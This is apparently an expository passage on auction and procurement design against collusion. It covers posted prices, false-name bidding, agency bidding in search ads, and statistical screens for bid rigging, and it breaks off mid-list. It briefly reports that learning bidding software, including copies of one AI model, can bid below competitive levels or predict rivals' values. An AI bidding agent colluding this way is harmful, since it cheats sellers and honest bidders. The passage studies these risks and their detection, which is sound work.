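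Strong group strategy-proofness does not stop a ring that pays its members. Goldberg and Hartline describe a group of 100 people deciding whether to share a cost of $100. One values the service at $0.99, 98 value it at $1, and one values it at $100. The mechanism serves the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share. If everyone is truthful, only the last person is served, and they pay $100 and gain nothing. If the first person claims a value of $1, everyone is served for $1 each. The first person loses a cent and the last gains $99. The mechanism is still group strategy-proof because the first person loses by lying, but the last person could bribe them to lie with two cents.

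### Posted prices

A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. Goldberg and Hartline proved that only mechanisms that offer each bidder a posted price are safe against pairs of bidders who can pay each other. They also proved that these mechanisms are safe against groups of any size.

Posted prices are safe because no member of a ring can change what another member is offered. To see why nothing else works, suppose one bidder's bid could improve another's terms. Let $x(b)$ be the first bidder's chance of winning with a bid of $b$. If its value is $v$, bidding $b$ instead costs it at most $(b-v)[x(b)-x(v)]$. Now divide the move from $v$ to $b$ into $k$ equal steps. A pair must not profit from any single step when the first bidder's true value is at the start of that step, so the second bidder's gain from each step can't exceed the first bidder's loss.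 Adding up the steps, the second bidder's total gain is at most

$$\frac{1}{k}(b-v)\,[x(b)-x(v)].$$

This holds however large $k$ is, so the gain must be zero.

The drawback is that the seller has to choose the price without learning from the bids. Goldberg and Hartline show that if the seller knows only that values lie between 1 and 100, any posted-price mechanism will in some cases earn less than 22% of what the best single price would have earned, even with unlimited supply.

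A seller who knows the distribution of bidders' values does better. In the five-bidder baseline, offering the object to one bidder after another at a price of 69.9 earns 58.2 on average, compared with 67.2 for the best auction when bidders don't collude. But a second-price auction with a reserve price of 69.9 earns just as much as the sequential offers if all five bidders collude, and more if they compete.

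Offering one object to several bidders in turn also does not meet Goldberg and Hartline's guarantee, because a later bidder can pay an earlier one to refuse. In a fully safe mechanism, each bidder's chance of getting the object must not depend on the others' answers. With five bidders and one object, the seller could offer it to one bidder chosen at random, but that earns only 25 in the baseline.

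Scarcity creates another problem if the seller draws lots among everyone who accepts the price, because a ring can improve its odds by having extra members accept. Suppose the price is 50, a ring member and an outsider each value the object at 80, and a second ring member values it at 30. If all three are truthful, the second member declines, and the ring wins half the time and earns 15 on average. If the second member also accepts, the ring wins two-thirds of the time, passes the object to the member who wants it and earns 20 on average. The seller still receives 50, but the outsider's chance of winning falls from a half to a third.

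Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, proves that a fixed price per unit is the only reallocation-proof way to buy identical units, but if no supplier accepts the price, the buyer gets none. If suppliers can't pay one another, the price can vary a little. The buyer announces in advance a price for each possible number of remaining suppliers. Suppose the prices are 80 for three suppliers, 60 for two and 40 for one, and that three suppliers with costs of 30, 70 and 90 can each make one unit. The supplier with a cost of 90 leaves at 80, the one with a cost of 70 leaves at 60, and the last supplies a unit at 40. The suppliers could raise the price only if one of them agreed to sell below cost. Hagen found that when suppliers' costs come independently from the same distribution, the buyer does best by setting the same price however many suppliers remain.

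In a large market, the price can depend on the bids and still be fairly safe from collusion. For goods in unlimited supply, such as software licences, Goldberg and Hartline count how many bids reach each possible price, round those counts down to a randomly placed grid, and choose the price that would earn most on the rounded counts. A small group can rarely move a count past a grid point. If 100 bids reach a price and each grid point is double the last, two colluders have at most a 5.8% chance of being able to change the rounded count. This protection disappears once the number of colluders reaches a third of the count. A few colluding firms would be well below that limit, but all the customers of a popular AI model might not be.

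### Selling to the whole ring

A ring has to get its members to reveal their values and agree on how to share the gain, which is costly. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort built this bargaining into the seller's problem as a constraint on what the ring can do. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) reports that Laffont and Martimort found in 1997 that collusion costs the seller nothing if bidders' values are independent. In 2000 they found that it does cost the seller something if the values are correlated. Even a slight correlation lets the seller take the whole surplus from bidders who don't collude, using bets of the kind Crémer and McLean devised, but with two colluding bidders it earns the seller only slightly more than no correlation would.

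Both results rely on simple models with two bidders. Che and Kim found a more general method, which is in effect to sell to the ring as a whole. Suppose a buyer needs one job done, and two suppliers have costs drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. In a second-price auction the buyer pays 66.7 on average if they compete, but 100 if they collude and 100 is the highest bid allowed. Che and Kim change who pays whom:

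1. Each supplier names a price, and the one with the lower price does the job.
2. The buyer pays 66.7 to the supplier that lost.
3. The loser pays the winner the price it named.

In equilibrium, a supplier with cost $c$ names a price of $50+c/3$, so suppliers with costs of 30 and 60 name prices of 60 and 70. The buyer pays 66.7 to the higher-cost supplier, which keeps 6.7 and passes 60 on to the lower-cost supplier, which does the job and makes a profit of 30. The suppliers have nothing to gain by colluding, because the buyer pays 66.7 whatever prices they name and the lower-cost supplier already does the job. The buyer could get the same result by hiring the two as a consortium for 66.7 and letting them choose who does the work.

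With three or more bidders, the method also works for almost all patterns of correlated values, and the seller can take the whole surplus despite collusion. If there are exactly three bidders, this requires at least one of them to have more than two possible values. The loss from correlation that Laffont and Martimort found is therefore mostly a problem with two bidders. The method also works against rings that leave some bidders out, provided values are independent and the seller can name two bidders who would belong to any ring.

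Che and Kim make the demanding assumptions that bidders don't mind risk, can afford losses and collude only after they have agreed to take part. If the two suppliers' costs are 90 and 96, the cheaper one receives 80 for a job that costs it 90, and the other has to add 13.3 to the buyer's payment. Suppliers who could compare costs beforehand would refuse to take part whenever both costs were above 66.7, which happens one time in nine.

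*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) later allowed bidders to collude on whether to take part. It found that the seller can still earn as much as without collusion if at least one bidder is outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if the best auction would leave the object unsold often enough. Otherwise the seller must sometimes refuse to sell to ring members. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* also shows that sellers can recover some or all of the loss from collusion by exploiting what colluding bidders hide from one another.

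### Whether same-model bidders have secrets

Hidden information limits a ring because members have a reason to lie to one another. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) gives an example from blockchains, where users pay a fee to have a miner record their transactions. A miner could privately offer a discount to a user who can't afford the posted fee. But users who could afford it would then claim they couldn't, and the miner would lose money on them. The deal is safer for a miner who can tell what each user would pay.

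In the five-bidder baseline, the best auction earns 67.2 by leaving the object unsold when no value exceeds 50. Suppose the seller instead charges the five bidders a fixed total of 67.2 and asks for the same allocation. The bidders would prefer to always give the object to whoever values it most, which would create 83.3 of value on average and leave them 16.1 after the payment. But members would need at least 16.7 in profits to report their values truthfully, so the plan is about 0.5 short. They could carry it out if they could predict one another's values.

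The seller would still collect 67.2 if the bidders had already signed up. Prediction does more harm before they do. A bidder that knows only its own value expects at least to break even, but a group that could predict all five values would refuse to sign up whenever the highest was below 67.2, which happens 14% of the time.

Bidders that share a model can predict one another's values better when those values come from the model than when they come from private information. A builder whose cost depends on its own wage contracts still knows something its rivals don't. But if it estimates its cost by asking the model to read the public tender, a rival can ask its own copy the same question. At the error correlation of 0.91 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found for single answers from one model, the typical gap between two copies' answers is only 42% of the typical error in either, so a bidder can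 use its own answer to predict its rival's much more accurately than it can predict the true cost.

An auctioneer can use sample lots to test whether sharing a model helps agents predict each other's values. Each agent gets the public documents and its own private instructions, then estimates a rival's value. If the estimates are much more accurate when the rival uses the same model, the auctioneer shouldn't rely on a mechanism that works only if agents can hide information from one another.

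### One party behind several names

A bidder can also form a coalition with itself by registering under several names. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara (2004) call a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. A second-price auction for one object is false-name-proof, since extra bids can only raise the price the bidder pays.

Selling several objects at once is harder. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to this case. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner for the loss it causes the others. Suppose one bidder values a pair of licences at 100, a second values the pair at 80, and neither wants just one. If both bid truthfully, the first bidder wins and pays 80. But the second can register two names and bid 100 for a different licence under each. It then wins both licences and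 pays nothing, because for each name, the best total for everyone else is 100 whether or not that name takes part.

Two separate firms could make the same bids. Chen, Micali and Valiant cite Ausubel and Milgrom's finding that two well-informed colluders can reduce both the seller's revenue and the total value created under VCG to zero.

Selling the two licences only as a pair, in a second-price auction, would stop the trick in this example. But the licences then couldn't go to two bidders who each want one, even if together they value them more. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof mechanism for selling combinations of objects always gives the objects to the bidders who value them most.

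AI agents make extra identities easier to run, but a shared model isn't evidence that two agents have the same owner. The auctioneer should check who controls and pays for each bidder. Those checks have a drawback in first-price auctions, where a bidding ring is harder to sustain if its members can bid under other names.

### Serving presumed honest bidders first

Some mechanisms use information about who is colluding. Chen and Micali (2012) designed one that gives objects to the right bidders even if the bidders split into coalitions whose members pay one another. Hagen explains that it does this by asking bidders to report their coalitions as well as their values.

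Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, use a prediction instead. Their conditional posted price mechanism sells several identical items to bidders who each want one:

1. A classifier trained on past data labels each bidder as a presumed colluder or a presumed honest bidder.
2. The auctioneer looks at the presumed honest bids from the lowest upwards. At each stage it either stops and sets a price at least as high as every bid it has seen, or gives up on selling to the next-lowest bidder and looks at that bid too.
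3. Presumed honest bidders who bid above the price buy first, and the auctioneer draws lots if there are too few items.
4. Presumed colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price.

Suppose two items are for sale. The presumed honest bids are 90, 70, 50 and 40, and the presumed colluders bid 80 and 60. After seeing 40 and 50, the auctioneer could set a price of 50 and sell to the bidders at 90 and 70. Or it could look at the next bid, 70, and make that the price, and the bidders at 90 and 80 would buy. It has to choose before seeing the 70, by estimating which option will create more value.

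A presumed honest bidder gains nothing by lying, because its bid can influence the price only if the auctioneer has already ruled out selling to it for less than it bid. The presumed colluders can't influence the price or take items from the presumed honest bidders. Kudva and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy for everyone, including the ring as a group, if the classifier makes no mistakes.

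If the classifier makes mistakes, truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy for honest bidders but not for the ring. A colluder the classifier misses can bid low to reduce the price. With $r$ items, the damage is limited if the classifier clears at least $r+1$ honest bidders, because the price can't fall below the $(r+1)$th-highest of their bids.

Wrongly accusing honest bidders does more harm. They have to wait for leftovers alongside colluders, who may bid high to crowd them out, and their bids no longer help to set the price. Kudva and colleagues compare the value created with what truthful bidding would achieve without the missed colluders. They prove that the average shortfall is at most

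$$N_F\times \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\;V_F-V_T)\right],$$

where $N_F$ is the number of wrongly accused bidders, $V_F$ is the highest value among them, and $V_T$ is the $(r+1)$th-highest value among the correctly cleared. Missed colluders don't add to this bound.

In simulations with 110 bidders, 10 items and uniformly distributed values, 90% of the bidders colluded in the worst case. VCG's revenue then fell to 49% of its level without collusion, while the conditional mechanism with a perfect classifier kept at least 93%. Even with a classifier that flipped a coin for each bidder, revenue, total value and honest bidders' share of that value stayed at 80% or more of their levels without collusion, however many bidders colluded. The lowest figure on any of these measures was 49% for VCG and 24% for an ordinary posted price. With exponentially distributed values, the lowest figures were 57% for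 the coin-flip version, 39% for VCG and 38% for the posted price.

Since random labels did so well, much of the protection probably comes from how the mechanism sets prices rather than from detecting colluders. But the auctioneer in these simulations knew how values were distributed and had many more bidders than items.

### Flagging everyone who uses a popular model

A classifier trained on bids might learn to flag every customer of a popular model, because copies tend to bid alike. If those customers aren't colluding, the classifier wrongly flags them all together, and the auctioneer can lose most of its honest bidders and the floor on the price. For example, if 15 of 20 bidders for 10 items use the model, flagging them leaves only five bidders, but the floor requires 11.

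In the five-bidder baseline with one object, suppose nobody is colluding. If the classifier flags no one, the mechanism becomes a second-price auction and earns 66.7. If it flags four or all five bidders, the auctioneer's best option under the mechanism is to set a price of 69.9 in advance, which earns 58.2. Even if the four flagged bidders were a ring, a second-price auction with a reserve of 65 would earn more, about 61.3. The conditional mechanism therefore suits sales of many items to many bidders better than a single contract.

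Bidders would also respond to the labels, which Kudva and colleagues treat as fixed. If a firm learned that users of one model were served last, it could switch to another model or hide which one it used. A ring could do the same and gain priority over honest firms that kept the popular model.

The auctioneer should not treat a shared model as proof of collusion. When training a classifier to detect collusion, it can include known honest bidders who use the model and measure how often the classifier accuses them. If the shared model is the only evidence against a group of bidders, the auctioneer should not flag them and should protect itself with a reserve price.

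## Handling bidders that use the same intermediary in online advertising

Rival advertisers often hire the same marketing agency to bid for them. The agency chooses which search terms to bid on and sets the bids, usually with software, so an agency that works for two rivals controls both their bids. Most of the large American agencies belong to one of seven networks, each of which bids for its agencies' clients from a central trading desk. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) found that intermediaries bid for about 75% of the Google advertising slots in their data.

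A search engine holds an auction whenever someone searches for a term, or keyword, that advertisers have bid on. Advertisers pay only when a user clicks their ad. Google also weights bids by a quality score for each ad, which the examples here leave out.

When only one slot is for sale, an agency can act like a bidding ring in a second-price auction. Suppose its two clients value the slot at 10 and 8, and an outsider values it at 4. The first client pays 8 if all three bid their values, but only 4 if the agency holds back the second client's bid.

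### Two slots

Search engines usually sell several slots at once under the generalized second-price rule. The highest bidder gets the top slot and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on.

Suppose the top slot gets 20 clicks an hour and the second slot gets 10, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 4. Bidding one's value is no longer always best. If everyone did so, the advertiser who values a click at 10 would earn 20 × (10 − 8) = 40 in the top slot, but could earn 10 × (10 − 4) = 60 by dropping to the second slot.

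In the equilibrium that economists usually study, each advertiser below the top slot bids the price at which it would be equally happy one slot higher. The advertiser at 8 earns 10 × (8 − 4) = 40 in the second slot, so it bids 6, because 20 × (8 − 6) is also 40. An agency changes the result as follows:

| Agency's clients | Bid of advertiser at 8 | Bid of advertiser at 4 | Search engine's revenue |
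|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 160 |
| Advertisers at 10 and 8 | Just over 4 | 4 | 120 |
| Advertisers at 10 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 80 |

The search engine loses most when the agency represents the strongest and weakest advertisers. The agency bids zero for the client that values a click at 4, which makes the second slot free and costs the search engine 40. The independent advertiser, which values a click at 8, now finds the second slot more attractive and lowers its bid from 6 to 4. This saves the agency's other client 40.

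### Why the payment rule matters

*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) compares this rule with the VCG mechanism, which Facebook uses. VCG charges each winner for the clicks that other bidders lose because of it. Under VCG, independent advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them, whatever an agency does, so the agency can't induce them to bid less.

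In the main example from Decarolis and colleagues, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots get 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. VCG and the generalized second-price auction both raise 96 if everyone competes. If one agency represents the advertisers at 5 and 3, VCG raises 86. The generalized second-price auction also raises 86 if the agency sticks to bids that could pass for competitive ones, but 82 if it doesn't. Decarolis and colleagues prove that VCG raises at least as much as the generalized second-price auction whenever the agency's bids keep the advertisers ranked by value.

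The ranking is surprising because VCG is known to be vulnerable to collusion. VCG is also more efficient. An agency may want to move a client to a lower slot to help another client, but the demoted client can leave the agency. In one VCG example, such a move would raise three clients' combined profit from 650 to 655, but the demoted client would earn 145 when it could earn 150 by bidding on its own. Decarolis and colleagues show that under VCG, the threat of leaving always keeps the slots in order of how much advertisers value clicks. Under the generalized second-price rule, an agency can bid so little for one client that the slot just above that client's becomes cheap. An independent advertiser then drops down to take it, and a client that values clicks less than that advertiser moves up.

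These results assume that advertisers know one another's values, and that the agency maximises its clients' combined profit but can't move money between them.

Competition between agencies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the five-advertiser example, revenue falls to 60 if one agency represents everyone except the advertiser at 3. If one agency represents the top two of those clients and another represents the bottom two, revenue recovers to 78 by the paper's formula. (The paper gives 88, which leaves one client's bid too high.) But if one agency represents the advertisers at 5 and 2 and the other represents those at 4 and 1, no stable set of bids exists, and bids may cycle.

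### What happened when agency networks grew

Decarolis and Rovigatti measured the effect on Google's revenue using about 6,000 large American advertisers and nearly 40 million keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. They grouped keywords into markets by meaning and by which advertisers bid on them. For each market, they calculated a standard concentration index by squaring the percentage share of clicks held by each network or independent agency and adding the results.

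Comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets could mislead, because a keyword that becomes fashionable may attract both higher bids and clients of one specialist agency. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore used the changes in concentration caused by 21 acquisitions of agencies by networks. If a network with 10% of a market buys an agency with 12%, the concentration index should rise by 2 × 10 × 12 = 240 points. If the agency has no clients in that market, the index shouldn't change. The expected prices of a few keywords are unlikely to motivate an acquisition, so these differences between markets are a reasonable substitute for an experiment.

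In markets affected by an acquisition, the index rose by 245 points on average, which cut Google's revenue by an estimated 11.3%. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 6% to 17%. The average price per click fell by only about 3%, and the estimated changes in the number of searches and keywords were too imprecise to interpret. Lower prices therefore explain the whole loss only if prices fell most on the keywords that earn Google the most.

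The estimate also covers more than coordinated bids in a single auction. After acquisitions, advertisers bid less often on rivals' brand names. An agency can also show two clients' ads in different postcodes or at different times of day, so that they don't compete in the same auctions. Some of the loss could have innocent causes, such as better data that improves clients' quality scores. Clients may not keep all the savings, since Decarolis and Rovigatti cite agency fees of about 17% of advertising spending.

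### Finding coordination in a search engine's records

A platform can look for coordination directly, because it records every bid and the agency that placed it. *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues, 2023) uses such records from a large search engine for 71 keywords in 2010 and 2011. On each keyword, one agency represented exactly two advertisers.

Their test infers each advertiser's value from its bid. In the five-advertiser example, the agency's client with a value of 3 would bid 2.3 in competition, and the test would correctly infer 3. If the agency bids 1.8 for it, the implied value is 2, the same as that of the advertiser just below. A bid of 1.6 implies a value of 1.6, which is too low for the slot the client holds. One auction isn't enough to distinguish an agency bidding 1.8 from a client whose value really is 2. But quality scores change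 constantly, and over many auctions a coordinated client's implied value keeps tracking that of the advertiser just below.

The test classed 39 of the 71 keywords as coordinated, 36 of them in the milder form. For those 36, the search engine would have earned at most 7.9% more if the bids had been competitive (95% interval: 5.3% to 10.4%). About three-quarters of the difference came from independent advertisers paying less.

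The count of 36 may be too high. The test assigns a keyword to the milder form whenever it can't distinguish the two implied values, so noisy data, or two advertisers with similar values, could look like coordination. The test also misses agencies that divide up keywords, because it only works when both clients bid in the same auction.

### When each advertiser's software learns for itself

Software can produce low bids even if no agency coordinates it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) simulated search auctions with up to five advertisers, using Q-learning and neural networks. Programs bidding for separate advertisers tended to bid below the competitive benchmarks under both the generalized second-price rule and VCG. VCG raised about the same revenue or less, which weakens the case for switching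 to it when the problem is learning software rather than an agency.

A shared intermediary reduced revenue further. The effect was smaller with Q-learning, because a program that chooses several bids at once has far more combinations to try.

Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* that the auctioneer earned substantially more under the generalized second-price rule when the bidding programs had less detailed data on rival bids. But in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, more feedback raised revenue. A platform should therefore test a change in feedback under its own payment rule.

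### Coordinating bidders that maximise value

Many advertisers tell their software to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. Such a program bids above an ad slot's value when it has profit from other auctions to spend. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, studied a simple way to coordinate these programs in repeated second-price auctions:

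1. The service compares its clients' values for the slot.
2. It lets the client with the highest value bid as its program chooses.
3. It bids zero for the others.

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two highest client values and $d$ the best outside bid. If all the clients' values come from the same distribution, coordination raises every client's average profit, for any program that bids at least its value, when

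$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,v_2-d)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\max(0,d-v_1)].$$

The left side of the condition is what the winner saves because the second client stays out. The right side is the most it can lose by overbidding and beating an outsider who values the slot more. When the condition fails, coordination can reduce every client's profit.

In one simulation, four clients' values and the outside bid were all uniform between 0 and 1. Coordination raised the clients' combined value per auction from 0.774 to 0.800 and cut their payments (calculated by subtraction) from 0.851 to 0.498. When they bid separately, they paid more than the slots were worth to them. Four clients would get an average of 0.800 by winning every auction, so coordination shut out the outsiders almost completely. Guan and colleagues assume that outsiders don't change their bids in response, but real advertisers probably would.

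Coordination can hurt an individual client when the clients value slots differently. Suppose an outsider always bids 4, and two kinds of auction alternate. Client A values the slot at 10 in the first kind and at nothing in the second, while client B values it at 8 in both. If they bid separately, B can win both auctions. It pays 10 to beat A in the first and 4 in the second, a total of 14 for a value of 16. If they coordinate, A wins the first auction and B wins only the second. The clients' combined value rises from 16 to 18, but B's falls from 16 to 8. B's profit rises from 2 to 4, but B is still worse off by its own measure because it asked its software to seek value rather than profit.

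The service could compensate B with money, but like any ring it would also have to stop its clients from exaggerating their values.

### Telling three arrangements apart

Low prices and bids that move together can arise in three ways, and a platform can observe different things in each:

| Arrangement | What the platform can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A service deliberately coordinates its clients | The agency behind each bid, and whether clients avoid competing with one another | Require separate bidding, raise reserve prices or change the payment rule |
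| A service runs the same code separately for each client | The same agency behind the bids, but clients that treat one another like any other rival | Check that the separation is real, and test different feedback and reserves |
| Separate firms rent the same model | Separate accounts, and the shared model only if the firms disclose it | Ask which model they use, and compare it with others in test auctions |

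The most important feature of a bidding service is whose profit its software maximises. A program trained to maximise all the clients' combined profit will coordinate their bids even if nobody tells it to. Separate copies that each maximise one client's profit may still learn to bid low, but their objective doesn't reward them for lowering a bid to help another client.

The platform can test for coordination by leaving one client's ad out of a random set of auctions, long enough for the software to react. If it removes the client at 10 in the one-slot example, a coordinating service would raise the other client's bid to 8, whereas separate code would already have been bidding 8. The platform should repeat the test by removing an outsider with a similar bid, since under the generalized second-price rule an advertiser may react to the loss of any rival. For firms that rent the same model, it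 can compare the test's results for pairs that share a model and pairs that don't.

Switching between the generalized second-price rule and VCG does nothing when there is only one slot, because the two rules are then identical. A reserve price of 7 would make the agency's client pay 7 instead of 4, but it would also prevent the outsider, who bids 4, from winning any auction that the clients skipped. In 2017, Google introduced higher reserves that varied by keyword. Decarolis and Rovigatti warn that large increases would mostly hurt small advertisers who don't share an agency.

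A platform can also offer advertisers its own bidding service, which replaces the agency but gives the seller control of both sides of the auction. Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, found that platforms can use their better information to raise revenue significantly, at the expense of independent advertisers. Decarolis told the American Economic Association that regulators should monitor such moves because they could help platforms preserve their monopoly power.

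## Screening procurement bids for rigging

A government that buys roads or school milk usually has only the sealed bids and the bidders' names to check for signs of rigging, whereas a search engine's operator knows which agency placed each bid. The government can use a screen, a statistical test that flags bidding data for closer investigation. A screen can't prove a conspiracy, because bids alone don't show what the firms said to one another.

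Rings leave different traces depending on how they work. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, list four methods that the OECD distinguishes: members submit cover bids, which they intend to lose, or stay out of the tender, or take turns winning, or divide up customers or territories. An analyst can start with the screens that need the least data:

| Screen | Data needed | Typical errors |
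|---|---|---|
| Bid spread | At least three bids per tender | Flags firms with similar costs, and misses rings that face outsiders |
| Recurrent losers | Names of bidders and winners | Flags strong honest firms, and misses rings whose members stay out |
| Gaps around the winning bid | All bids in many tenders | Misses rings when the data mix rigged and honest tenders |
| Near ties | All bids, plus later rounds or firms' past wins | Misses rings that leave few near ties |
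| Cost tests | All bids, plus distance and workload | Flags firms with a common cost the analyst can't see, and misses rings that rank bids by cost |
| Machine learning | Bids from known cartels | Flags honest tenders in unfamiliar markets |

### Bid spread

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. Bids of 100, 102, 103 and 105 have a mean of 102.5 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so the coefficient is 2.0%. For bids of 100, 108, 115 and 125, it is 9.5%.

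Honest bids spread out because firms' costs differ. A cover bid only has to lose without looking absurd, so a firm can ignore its own costs and bid slightly above the chosen winner. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) describes some Swiss rings that coordinated even more closely. Their members brought draft bids to a meeting and used the average to set both the winning bid and the losing ones.

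Imhof and colleagues found that rigging typically reduced the spread of bids in markets in Switzerland, Brazil, Finland, Sweden and the Japanese region of Okinawa. The normal spread varied between markets, even within a country, so there is no universal cut-off. A coefficient of 2% is suspicious only if similar honest tenders have a wider spread. Rigging had little effect on the spread in Ohio's school milk tenders, most of which drew three bids or fewer.

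A single outsider can hide a ring from this screen. If an honest firm adds a bid of 115 to the first set above, the coefficient rises from 2.0% to 5.6%.

### Recurrent losers

Some governments publish who bid and who won, but not the losing bids. Villamil and Kertész used such records for 200,065 public works contracts that district offices in the Philippines awarded from 2017 to 2025. They screened for pairs of firms in which one wins unusually often when the other also bids.

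The screen assumes that every bidder in a tender has the same chance of winning. If two firms meet in three tenders with 15 bidders each, the chance that one particular firm wins all three is 1 in 3,375. The screen flags a pair if their results are too unlikely under this assumption, after correcting for the large number of pairs tested. It flagged 8,728 winner-loser relationships. In one office, two firms met in 171 tenders, and one won 164 while the other won none.

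The screen's main weakness is that it assumes all bidders have an equal chance of winning. A firm that owns the nearest quarry may honestly beat the same rivals year after year, and the screen will eventually flag it. Villamil and Kertész find it especially suspicious when the screen flags a pair in both directions. In one such case, two firms entered 145 tenders together and won 67 and 64 of them. But two honest firms that were much stronger than the other bidders could produce the same result.

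Official investigations give the screen modest support. All ten offices named in them had flagged relationships from 2023 to 2025, but so did about three-quarters of all offices. More usefully, two of the three offices referred for suspected bid rigging were among the twelve with the largest share of tenders affected by flagged relationships.

Bids may be rigged even in markets with no flagged pairs. In these markets, 32% of contracts had only one bidder, compared with 15% elsewhere. Some of those single bids could come from rings whose other members didn't bid.

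### Gaps around the winning bid

*Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) examines 7,111 city and 78,272 national first-price tenders in Japan and finds surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one.

A large enough gap can't be competitive, because the winner could have charged more at no risk. Let $D(b)$ be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of $b$, and let $c$ be its cost. If $b$ is its best bid, a higher bid $b'$ can't earn more:

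$$(b-c)D(b)\ \ge\ (b'-c)D(b').$$

Rearranging gives

$$bD(b)-b'D(b')\ \ge\ c\,[D(b)-D(b')].$$

The right side can't be negative, because costs aren't negative and a higher bid never wins more often, so $D(b')/D(b)\le b/b'$. A firm that wins 20% of the time with a bid of 100 should win at most 19.8% of the time with a bid of 101. If no rival ever bids between 100 and 101, the firm would still win 20% of the time at 101, so a competitive firm would raise its bid.

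This reasoning holds whatever the firms know about one another and however closely their costs are correlated. It also holds for averages over many tenders, so the analyst doesn't have to know any firm's cost. But it doesn't carry over directly to auctions where the bidders are buyers. Costs can't fall below zero, whereas a buyer's value has no natural upper limit, so the analyst would have to assume one.

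Chassang and colleagues suggest that rings may leave gaps because authorities already look for tied and nearly tied bids.

The Japanese bids also looked suspicious when tested for small cuts instead of increases. In the city of Tsuchiura, a firm that cut its bid by 2% would have raised its average chance of winning from 23% to 66%. If its original bid was 5% above cost, its expected profit would have risen by about 70%. A firm with a thin profit margin has good reason not to cut its bid, but it also has more to gain from raising it, so testing both changes together is more powerful than testing either alone. In Tsuchiura, the test for a small increase implied that at most 87% of bids were competitive. Adding the test for a cut and a check for tied bids lowered that limit to 40%, assuming that firms bid at least 2.5% above cost.

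The screen agrees fairly well with what investigators found. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data. In three of the groups, the gaps disappeared after the investigation began. They persisted among makers of pre-stressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

Failing the screen doesn't prove collusion, since a firm that badly misjudges its rivals can fail too. The calculation also assumes that winning one contract doesn't change a firm's costs on the next. Chassang and colleagues argue that realistic effects of this kind wouldn't explain the Japanese pattern.

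### Near ties

When two competing firms bid almost the same amount, each should be about equally likely to have the lower bid. If the same kind of firm keeps winning these near ties, someone may have chosen the winner in advance.

Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi (2022) applied a version of this idea to Japan's national tenders, which had a secret reserve price. When every bid was above the reserve, as happened in about a quarter of tenders, the ministry announced the lowest bid and the firms bid again. If two competing firms nearly tied in the first round, either might be lower in the second, whereas a bidding ring's chosen winner has to stay lowest in every round. The screen needs a second round of bidding, which many buyers never hold.

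*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) develops a test that works with a single round of bidding. Rings often give a contract to the firm that already holds it, or to a member that hasn't won recently. Competitive bidding can produce the same pattern, because the current supplier may have lower costs and a firm with little work may bid lower. So the test compares only firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. If the firms are competing, the two groups should be alike in everything fixed before the bidding, including who held the last contract and how much work each firm has. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity test, because it looks for a sudden jump in these characteristics at the point where losing becomes winning.

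Kawai and colleagues compared narrow winners with narrow losers in bidding for Ohio school milk contracts from 1980 to 1990. Three dairies near Cincinnati faced charges of rigging bids, and their representatives testified that they had agreed not to undercut whichever of them already supplied a district. Among the accused dairies, narrow winners were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier. There was no significant difference in the other tenders, although that sample was more than ten times as large. The agreement is barely visible in win rates alone. Existing suppliers won 84% of the contracts they bid for when all the bidders were accused dairies and 81% when none were, leaving out two years when the ring broke down.

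In municipal tenders in Japan's Tohoku region, bidders who won narrowly were also more likely to hold the previous contract and had less work recently. These differences appeared mostly in tenders with high bids, where collusion is more likely. None of these firms had been prosecuted, so the result is less certain than the one from Ohio.

The test has little usable data if a ring keeps its cover bids well above the winner's, but such a ring leaves the gaps that Chassang and colleagues look for, so an analyst should run both tests.

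### Cost tests

If the buyer knows where the firms are based and how much work they have, it can check whether bids follow costs. A paving firm far from the site has to haul materials further, and a busy firm has less spare capacity, so both should bid higher.

Robert Porter and Douglas Zona (1993) studied road-paving contracts by comparing the losing bids of suspected ring members with those of other firms. Kawai and colleagues report that the suspects' losing bids didn't respond to distance or workload, which suggests that they were cover bids. The method needs a list of suspects.

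Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye (2003) proposed two tests that don't need such a list. The analyst first predicts each firm's bid from the distance and workload of that firm and its rivals.

- The independence test calculates the residual correlation between each pair of firms' bids. It should be close to zero if the firms are competing and the analyst has controlled for everything they all know.
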